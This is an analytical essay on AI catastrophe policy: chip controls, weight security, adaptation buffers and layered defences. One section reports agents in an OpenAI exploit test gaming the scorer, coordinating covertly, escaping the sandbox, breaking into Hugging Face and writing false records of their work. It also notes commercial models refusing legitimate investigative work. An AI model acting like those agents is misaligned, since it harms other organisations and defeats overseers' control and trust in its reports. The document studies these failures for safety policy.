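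AI is a clear case of deep opacity because developers do not program a model's abilities into it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose designers could rely on well-developed physics. AI developers spend months processing enormous amounts of text on tens of thousands of chips, then examine the finished model to see what it can do. This is how Anthropic learned that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at breaking into computers.

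Tests find only the abilities that testers look for. A model can also become more capable after its release, when people train it further, connect it to other software or find better ways to use it. Müller's data analyst, who could not know what later methods would reveal in a published dataset, had much the same problem.

### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

Hendrycks and his two co-authors, a former head of Google and the founder of an AI data company, want governments to control AI much as they control nuclear material. They think rival powers can deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Terrorists are harder to deter, so governments have to limit what they can do. Their plan for doing this has three parts.

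The first is control of chips. Anyone selling advanced AI chips would need a licence naming the buyer, and buyers would have to report every resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records. The chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down if somebody moved them to a forbidden country.

The second part protects a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to guard the weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but think that keeping them from a major power's spies would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They worry more about developers publishing weights for anyone to download, because nobody can take the weights back. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of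 any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

The third part is safeguards on the models. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, check the identity of scientists who need fuller access, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. The law would presume developers partly responsible if somebody used their models to cause great harm, which would give them a reason to keep improving the safeguards.

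Chips are the most convincing chokepoint in this plan. Few companies can make the best ones, and satellites can spot the large data centres that hold them. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a correlation above 95 percent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. But controlling chips keeps an ability from terrorists only while that ability requires a great many chips.

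### The adaptation buffer

That requirement falls quickly. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that, according to Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. If costs kept falling at that rate, then

*cost after t years = first cost × 10^(−t/2),*

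and a model that cost $100 million to train would come within reach of a group with $100,000 after six years. The group would not have to wait that long if another developer published a similar model's weights.

The policy researcher Helen Toner bases her argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) on this fall in cost. A government can track the most advanced models by watching the few companies with enough chips to train them, but to keep one particular ability from terrorists, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

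She therefore wants governments to treat the delay as an adaptation buffer, the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. During that time people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They can help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment and develop drugs that work against many viruses. The buffer is useful only if

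*time to notice the ability + time to build defences < time until it is widely available.*

This lets the response begin before the first attack, so it can work even against an attack too fast to contain. It also partly overcomes deep opacity, because a few testers can learn from the first models with an ability what everyone will be able to do later. It doesn't protect against an ability that nobody tests for.

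Toner supports two ways of lengthening the buffer. Developers can keep their newest models private for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting particular dangers, for example by measuring how much a model helps novices with laboratory work.

Toner disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than it first appears. She reads them as wanting to prevent the spread of dangerous models indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. She has noticed that other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, often want a delay of only a year or two. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much freedom to give up for a longer delay, and whether to put more effort into securing the delay or into using it to adapt.

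Toner also acknowledges limits to her argument. If AI advances very quickly, people may face several new threats at once, along with economic and political turmoil, and she doubts they would cope well. A new technique might also suddenly make models that everyone already has much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Finally, the argument does not cover the danger that people lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. People have no experience with that danger, although they have long dealt with criminals who acquire better tools.

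Early evidence on how well governments use such time is discouraging. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that could help novices make known germs, and suggested expanding disease surveillance. The American budget for genomic surveillance then fell by more than half.

### When government action is extraordinary

The journalist Derek Thompson draws the opposite conclusion from AI's opacity. He argues that AI is abnormal because its dangers surprise even its developers, and that this can justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote their essay partly in reply.

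They identify three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that is expected but not yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for instance through an emergency order. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification should be.

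By this standard, Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest, and accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time. They object to going much further. To delay the spread of a dangerous ability for long, a government would have to license new models, restrict the publication of weights and perhaps control paid access to models over the internet. The same questions would soon arise about another digital technology, so the powers would keep growing. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop.

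The marks show how burdensome a measure is better than they show whether it is needed. A ban on building mirror bacteria would have at least the first mark, since nobody has demonstrated the harm, but waiting for a demonstration might be fatal. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution in such cases. They mainly argue that there is usually a less restrictive way to guard against AI misuse, because a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get.

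Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their alternative has a political weakness. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and local governments to spend money and work together, and the American federal government is not known for doing this well. Restricting a few AI companies takes one decision by the president, and it feels fair because it puts the burden on those who created the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan sensibly want governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, but that may take longer than the buffer lasts.

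### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues give a more systematic account of what adapting to AI would involve. They trace harm through five steps: somebody develops an ability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Measures at the first two steps change what AI can do or who has it. Adaptation takes the ability and its spread as given and addresses the last three steps.

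Avoidance, defence and remedy could each reduce the harm from terrorists who use AI to attack power grids. Avoidance makes an attack harder to attempt or riskier for the attackers, for example through agreements between countries to prosecute them. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, as when power companies use AI to protect their networks. Remedy limits the damage if an attack succeeds, through spare equipment and plans for rapid repair.

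Improvements at each step multiply. Suppose terrorists would make 100 attempts, a fifth would succeed, and each success would cost $1 billion, for a total of $20 billion. Halving the attempts, the success rate and the damage per success would reduce the total to $2.5 billion. None of these measures has to be close to perfect, which makes adaptation much easier than a ban that a single leak can defeat. But remedy contributes nothing if the damage is irreversible, so avoidance and defence must then prevent it.

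Avoidance also shows that the choice is not simply between prevention and response. For instance, screening DNA orders stops harmful events from starting but leaves the AI model unrestricted, so students and doctors can still use it to learn about viruses.

### Matches and fire codes

Nielsen doubts that safeguards on models can last. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. As intended, the model performed very badly when asked for human viruses. But its makers published it, and Nielsen thinks further training would almost certainly undo this protection quickly. Esvelt's group spent only a few hundred dollars retraining a published language model to be far more helpful with dangerous biology. Some organisations will also build unprotected models on purpose, because armies and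 drug companies have uses for them.

Nielsen compares such safeguards to making matches "safe". Societies deal with fire mainly by changing the match's surroundings, using slow-burning building materials, alarms and fire codes. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, or over $900 per person. The comparison supports resilience but also shows that it can be expensive.

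The example of fire safety is less reassuring about speed. Wood burns today as it did a century ago, so builders could learn from one fire how to prevent the next, whereas a new AI model may have abilities that the last one lacked. Nielsen himself points out that defences against new threats tend to develop only as fast as institutions act, and AI could outpace them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks that fixing problems as they arise will work well in the short term, as it has for thousands of inventions. He finds the strategy much harder to defend over the medium term, if AI far more capable than people speeds up the discovery of new weapons.

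Companies will provide some of the safety themselves. Nielsen observes that they do so when their own customers are harmed immediately and can see the cause, as with air crashes. They do much less when the harm is slow or falls on people who aren't their customers.

### Whether defence can keep up everywhere

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reject the hope that defensive technology will be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction on its present course. If dangerous abilities spread to everyone, including people who do not mind dying, defenders have to block every kind of weapon capable of mass destruction. Suppose there are ten such kinds, and defence has an independent 90 percent chance of keeping ahead in each. The chance that it keeps ahead in all ten is

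*0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 percent.*

Barnett and Scher expect some weapons, especially biological ones, to be much easier to make than to defend against. Mirror bacteria may be an example. Most of the evidence for resilience comes from successful defense against hackers, so it is weak evidence that resilience would work against biological threats.

They want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the inspectors, agreements and chip controls that would let countries stop dangerous AI development together. They want governments to then halt work on the most advanced AI until scientists understand how to continue safely, which might take decades. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of extinction should want the ability to stop.

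That last argument is persuasive, since keeping the option to halt is less demanding than using it. The halt itself is harder to defend. It would have all the problems of controlling chips, require rivals to trust one another, and delay medical and other benefits for everyone. Barnett and Scher concede it would be difficult to carry out. But their objection to relying on defence does not depend on whether a halt is feasible, and both approaches could fail.

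### How much delay there is

The buffer is now short. AISI estimates that downloadable models lag four to seven months behind the leading models on cyber tasks. A company that patches its own software within weeks can use that time well, but replacing old hospital computers takes years. Repairing the DNA-screening software also took longer than seven months, although the lag may be different in biology.

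A Chinese company, Moonshot, has tried to make a downloadable model less dangerous. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, reports The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent. The company therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement,

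*(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17 percent,*

and the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. A model can apparently learn most of what hacking requires from ordinary programming, which is what one would expect of a dual-use skill. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so other people can now train the model on the missing material.

The result is some evidence for Nielsen's view of safeguards, though a single test of one method cannot show that no safeguard will work. An American licensing law would not have bound Moonshot, so the ban that Hendrycks and colleagues want on publishing dangerous weights would need China's agreement.

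Detection is also becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) finds that people are losing some of their ability to oversee the most advanced models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools and works for long periods with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of problems called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in public products to measure the models' full ability. It had put the agents in test environments that were meant to be cut off from the internet.

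Nobody had told the agents to attack another company. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, some of the problems they were given may have been impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for ways to cheat and began leaving messages for one another on an internal system that OpenAI had provided for another purpose. Of the problems they discussed there, 93 percent were among the 198 unsolved ones.

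Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems sometimes cheat to get a high score, but OpenAI had not expected large numbers of agents to coordinate, find a previously unknown flaw in other software, escape the test environment and break into another company's systems.

Warning signs appeared weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents first used the internal system for messages in May, during training, and around 26 May a team at OpenAI noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the internal system. They shut the system down and fixed the flaws they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July agents reached the internet by another route, and they broke into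 Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Counting from 26 May, OpenAI had 46 days before the break-in. It detected the problem more than once in that time but did not recognise how serious it was. Its incident-response managers did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents, and the company has acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to act sooner. Merck's scientists failed in a similar way with Vioxx, when an early clue had a more comforting explanation.

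Hugging Face responded faster. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the intrusion within days. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security staff received a new alert on 19 July and linked their agents to the intrusion on 20 July, when they found that the agents held stolen credentials that Hugging Face had reported missing. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

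Safeguards meant to prevent misuse of AI also hindered the response to the intrusion. Hugging Face's staff wanted AI to help them analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used a downloadable Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face makes its living from shared models and so has an interest in this lesson, but the example does show that restricting access can hinder defenders. OpenAI later gave the company access to models with fewer restrictions, roughly as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for trusted users.

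### What the investigators found

OpenAI let outsiders examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe an inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment for the work.

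About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within hours of the first message, the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They wrongly concluded from a published paper that the automatic scorer would disqualify obvious cheats, so they worked for days to make their answers look honest. The most common reason they recorded for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

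This differs from OpenAI's first account, which described agents trying to steal solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the solutions better would not have removed the most common reason for the attack.

The investigators rarely saw signs that agents wanted to deceive people, although more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately false records of what an agent had done. The false records they saw were tests that a reader could easily notice. The findings cover only one week, and Greenblatt notes that the inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the earlier events in May and June, or whether the company's planned repairs would work.

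METR has since called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes addressed it. OpenAI's review suggests that training contributed. Some agents had received rewards after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and the behaviour became more common during one of the main model's training runs. An investigation could take months, and developers may release several new models in that time.

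### What changed, and whether anyone should have foreseen it

OpenAI stopped the test and, at first, blocked outside network access for all similar research. By 25 July it had ended all training and use of the research model that caused most of the damage. Its longer-term plan covers containment, monitoring, training and incident handling. In later experiments, models given ChatGPT's setup and instructions were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. That is encouraging for the public products, but companies will still need to test models without such protections to find out what the models can do. Hugging Face repaired the flaws and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes, on any day of the week.

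The harm was small enough to learn from. The agents read five customer datasets and copied some private code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models. Much of the limit on the harm was luck, because the agents were trying to do well on a test and had no reason to destroy anything. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but it is a reasonable argument against counting on the next failure to do as little harm.

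On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state is seeking court orders, penalties of $2,500 for each violation and any profits from the alleged misconduct (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

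That reply may help OpenAI rebut the charge that it was unusually careless, but it weakens any claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger. Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on how precisely one describes it. Nobody predicted that agents would break into Hugging Face to learn about a scoring program. But by early July OpenAI knew that its agents would take over systems they had no permission to use, and it could have stopped the test without predicting their next target.

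The lawsuit has none of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks. It responds to harm that has already happened, targets the company whose agents caused that harm, and goes through an ordinary court. If California wins, AI developers will have a stronger financial reason to prevent harm to strangers, which Nielsen thinks the market alone does not give them. But a lawsuit can begin only after something has gone wrong, so it would be little use against a first accident that nobody could repair.

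## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Lawsuits, product recalls and evacuations all come after something has gone wrong, so they are useful only if enough people survive to carry them out. The table compares the nine cases on whether that condition held and on four other questions. Three cases have two rows each because their two parts turned out differently. The answers are rough judgements made with hindsight, and "survive" refers to society as a whole, not to the victims.

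| Case | Could society survive the first failure? | Response window | Could people see the harm early? | Was there a chokepoint? | Did anyone know what to look for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the air, 1945 | No | None | No | Yes, one project | Yes |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | Yes | Hours | Yes | Yes, one government | Partly |
| Thalidomide | Yes | A few years at most | Only after births | Yes, drug makers | No |
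| CFCs | Yes | Decades | Only with instruments | Yes, a few producers | Not until 1974 |
| Nuclear material | Yes | Weeks | Yes, by inspection | Yes, the material | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Years | Partly | No | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Probably | Unknown | In laboratory tests | Partly, public funders | Partly |
| Mirror life | Perhaps not | Perhaps none | Unlikely | Weak, mainly funders | Partly |
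| Engineered pandemics | Probably | Days to months | Only with broad sequencing | Weak, DNA suppliers | Partly |
| Computer worms and break-ins | Yes | Hours to weeks | Usually | No | Partly |
| Bostrom's easy bomb | One attack, but not thousands | Days at most | No | No | Only if news spread first |
| Advanced AI | So far | Weeks to months | Through testing | Chips, for a time | Partly |

### Which answers favour which strategy

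The most important difference between the cases is whether humanity would survive the first failure. If the first failure could end humanity, nobody could learn from it, so prevention has to work however the cases differ in other ways. Igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic bomb test was such a danger, and mirror life may be another. One government could have cancelled the 1945 test, but many funders and laboratories would have to keep refusing to make mirror bacteria.

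If society can survive a first failure, the choice depends mostly on whether people can detect the harm, decide and act within the response window. The response to CFCs took twenty years but still came in time because the window was decades long. The people of Rongelap needed to be evacuated within hours but waited two days.

People rarely know beforehand how long they will have to respond, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest making a rough guess from how the damage would grow. An asteroid strike does enormous damage at once and leaves no time to respond. Other dangers grow by leverage, where a single step multiplies the damage, as when a few people in a chain of command start a nuclear war. Epidemics cascade through many smaller steps, which gives responders many chances to intervene. Responders can still fail to stop a cascade if it moves very fast, looks harmless at first or makes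 it harder for people to cooperate.

Early warning signs strengthen the case for rapid response, but only if people understand them. Merck had a strong clue about Vioxx's dangers four years before it withdrew the drug, and OpenAI's staff saw forbidden messages weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A chokepoint helps both prevention and rapid response, so it is a limited guide to choosing between them. Governments guard plutonium to prevent bombs, and they used the small number of CFC producers to stop a harm that had already begun. Encryption had no chokepoint, so officials could neither stop it from spreading nor recall it. Knowing what to look for also helps both regulators writing rules and monitors watching for trouble.

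The hardest cases combine a short window with a weak chokepoint or none. Engineered pandemics and the easy bomb are in this position, and AI models that anyone can download may be too. In these cases, neither prevention nor rapid response is dependable on its own.

The table leaves out what people lose by banning a technology. They would have lost far more from a permanent ban on gene-splicing than they probably would from a ban on mirror bacteria, even if the two dangers had looked the same.

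### Measures that combine the two strategies

Some measures prevent harms that nobody has identified. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by asking for evidence that it was safe, and a proof that a program cannot misuse its memory protects it against attacks nobody has invented yet. These measures depend on something people can check beforehand, such as whether safety data is missing or whether the code has a certain property.

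Such rules also restrict harmless things. If one in 50 gases that last for decades turned out to be seriously harmful, a rule covering all of them would restrict 49 harmless gases for each harmful one.

Other measures delay a danger so that people can prepare a response. The 1974 pause gave biologists time to design containment, and ten months of secrecy gave software makers time to repair their DNA-screening programs. Toner's adaptation buffer relies on the same idea and, like any delay, helps only if people use the time well.

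### Three layers of defence

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give a simple model of how prevention, response and resilience work together against human extinction. A danger causes extinction only if it gets past all three, so

*p = c × g × e.*

Here *c* is the chance that prevention fails and a catastrophe begins. The chance that the catastrophe then becomes global despite the response is *g*, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. If these chances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, the total is

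*0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001,*

or one in 1,000. Halving any one of the three halves the total.

A cut of the same number of percentage points reduces the total more when the chance being cut is smaller. Lowering *c* from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the total, while lowering *g* from 0.2 to 0.15 reduces it by a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise funders to ask how many times they can halve each chance. A chance close to 100 percent is often hard to halve. For example, once a large asteroid has hit the Earth, a global catastrophe is almost certain, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

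They usually favour investing in all three layers because the cheapest improvements in each layer run out. Suppose the first halving of the risk in any layer costs $1 million, and each further halving in that layer costs twice as much as the last. Spending $3 million on one layer halves the risk twice, to a quarter of its original level. Spending $1 million on each layer halves it three times, to an eighth. A funder with only $1 million has no such reason to spread the money, so the advice applies mainly to large budgets.

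The model also leaves out how the layers affect one another, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. For example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread of the disease but also slow research on a treatment.

The online post *Saving lives in normal times is better to improve the longterm future* accepts this arithmetic but questions whether extinction is the right thing to measure. Earlier layers come into use more often, so improving them also prevents catastrophes short of extinction. If 1,000 dangers had the chances above, about 100 would cause a catastrophe, 20 would become global and one would cause extinction. Halving *e* would reduce the expected number of extinctions from one to 0.5 but leave the number of catastrophes unchanged. Halving *c* would reduce extinctions just as much and also prevent 50 catastrophes, ten of which would have become global. The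 post concludes that it may be better to invest most in prevention and least in resilience.

It assumes that severe catastrophes become steadily rarer as the number of deaths rises, following a power law. By its calculation, if the aim is to minimise deaths in war, wars 1,000 times as deadly deserve only about 0.0016 percent as much spending.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that the objection depends heavily on this assumption. The very largest events are often bigger than a power law predicts because their causes differ from those of smaller events, and a new technology could be such a cause. But Cotton-Barratt agreed that society should lean more towards response, and especially prevention, than a plan concerned only with extinction would. This seems a fair compromise, because the objection is strong when the aim is to save lives in general, but past death tolls are weak evidence about a technology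 nobody has used.

### A blind spot shared by every layer

Deep opacity makes the model's numbers hard to trust. A danger that gets past prevention because nobody understands it may get past response and resilience for the same reason. The model can account for this in principle, because *g* and *e* are each the chance of failure after the previous layer has failed, but people estimate them by thinking about dangers they know.

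Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a blind spot that defeats all three layers together. The total risk becomes

*0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,*

about eleven times the original figure, and the blind spot accounts for 91 percent of it. Halving the chance of failure in any one layer now reduces the total by less than 5 percent, while halving the chance of a blind spot reduces it by about 45 percent. The formula has the same form as the one Ord and colleagues used for flawed safety arguments, and it depends just as heavily on a guess. If the blind spot led to extinction only one time in ten, the total would be about 0.002, which is still double the original figure.

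The reversed molecules of mirror bacteria could help them escape disease surveillance, immune systems and the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria, so a single property might defeat several defences. The ozone hole posed a milder version of this problem. Neither the chemists' forecasts nor the satellite's software allowed for such low ozone, because nobody had ever seen it.

Software engineers have tested whether separate safeguards fail independently. One way to make a program reliable is to have several teams write it independently, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this method in 1986 and found that versions failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, and some inputs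 are hard for everyone.

Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, every version fails on 10 percent of those, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1 percent of all inputs. If failures were independent, three versions would fail together once in a million inputs. But on hard inputs all three fail together once in 1,000 times, so the overall rate is

*0.1 × 0.1³ = 0.0001,*

or once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The extra versions still help a great deal, and later work by Les Hatton also found that they can be useful without being independent.

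Checks that share an input can all miss the same error. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a project on a satellite catalogue in which two supposedly independent checks used the same table of status codes. Neither could detect an error in the table, because both repeated it. Someone found the errors only after deciding that the results "felt thin" and rechecking the data against the catalogue's own definitions.

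AI could make shared blind spots more common. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if similar models write software, defend it and test it, all three may overlook the same flaws. It cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, ask the same question about methods for making AI safe. Ten methods that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail, and found that the cheaper methods based on human or AI feedback shared almost all their weaknesses. They stress that the analysis is exploratory.

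A less reliable safeguard can therefore reduce risk further than a more reliable one. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. Adding one that fails 5 percent of the time, but only when the first also fails, leaves a 5 percent risk that both fail. Adding one that fails 30 percent of the time for unrelated reasons leaves a 3 percent risk.

The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used arguments that differed in this way. Ord and colleagues describe a 2008 analysis which first argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Black holes that did not evaporate would be dangerous only if they could quickly lose their electric charge, which known physics makes unlikely. If both arguments were wrong, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. This last argument relies partly on observations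 of stars, so a mistake about evaporation would not necessarily undermine it.

### Protection that does not depend on knowing the threat

Some measures can reduce the damage from dangers nobody has identified. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend general safety standards for institutions that do risky work, regular searches for dangers nobody has considered, and ways to make sure new warnings reach the people who can act on them. Another suggestion is compulsory insurance against accidents, which would give companies a financial reason to look for their own dangers. However, insurers would struggle to price a danger nobody can describe, and they could not cover the losses from a global catastrophe.

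Response plans should not depend on the system that has failed. A plan for a power cut is useless if it is stored only on a computer that has lost power. Sites that disconnected from the network during the Morris worm outbreak had a similar problem.

Shelters are a more direct way to guard against extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention a proposal for underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always occupied. These might protect a few people from any germ. The benefit may be small because some isolated communities and submarine crews already have similar protection, and a shelter would be useless against a danger that reached everywhere.

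In the model, even modest protection against unknown dangers can be valuable. If shelters gave humanity a 20 percent chance of surviving the blind spot, the total risk would fall from about 0.011 to 0.009, about four times the reduction from halving one ordinary layer's chance of failure. The 20 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has a good way to measure the actual chance.

Reducing the general stresses that weaken every defence can also help. A regional war might never threaten human survival directly, but it could stop governments from cooperating against something that did. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of aviation's deadliest accident, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted flights to this one, which became too crowded for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Airport planners could have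 left spare room for diverted planes without predicting the attack or the collision.

### What the historical record leaves out

Successful prevention is hard to prove because it leaves no disaster to count. Before the year 2000, many computers stored only the last two digits of the year, and engineers feared that they would fail when "99" became "00". American government and industry spent about $100 billion on preventing this, according to *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington, 2002). No catastrophe followed, and people argued about whether the repairs had prevented one or the fears had been exaggerated. A successful response usually leaves clearer evidence, because there are victims, a known cause and a date when the harm stopped.

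Woodbury argues in *Measuring Prevention* (2005) that people can still measure prevention by evaluating its parts. Microsoft's researchers did this when they counted how many altered DNA sequences got past the screening software. Such tests are much better evidence than a year without incidents, but they cover only the threats that testers have thought of.

Failures that nobody survives are missing too, because nobody is left to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the danger. Suppose 100 planets like the Earth each have a 50 percent chance of a huge volcanic eruption, which observers survive on only one planet in ten. On average, 50 planets have no eruption, and observers survive on five of the other 50. Only five of the 55 planets with living observers, about 9 percent, have had an eruption. Observers who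 took 9 percent as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out the evidence from survival itself. Life would survive ten periods in a row only about 0.25 percent of the time if the true chance of an eruption were 50 percent per period, but about 43 percent of the time if it were 9 percent. Long survival is therefore strong evidence that the rate is low, and Thomas calculates that this cancels the bias. Someone on Earth would reach the same estimate as a Martian who saw the same record of eruptions but was never in danger.

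Thomas's argument is convincing for eruptions and asteroids, which have a long record. If it is right, it also weakens the criticism that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider's safety case was wrong to treat the Earth's survival as evidence. But it offers little reassurance about a new technology, which has hardly any record. If a test had a 1 percent chance of destroying the world, the world would survive it 99 percent of the time, so surviving one such test is almost no evidence that it was safe. After 50 separate tests, each with that risk, there would still be a 60 percent chance that everyone was alive and believed the tests were harmless.
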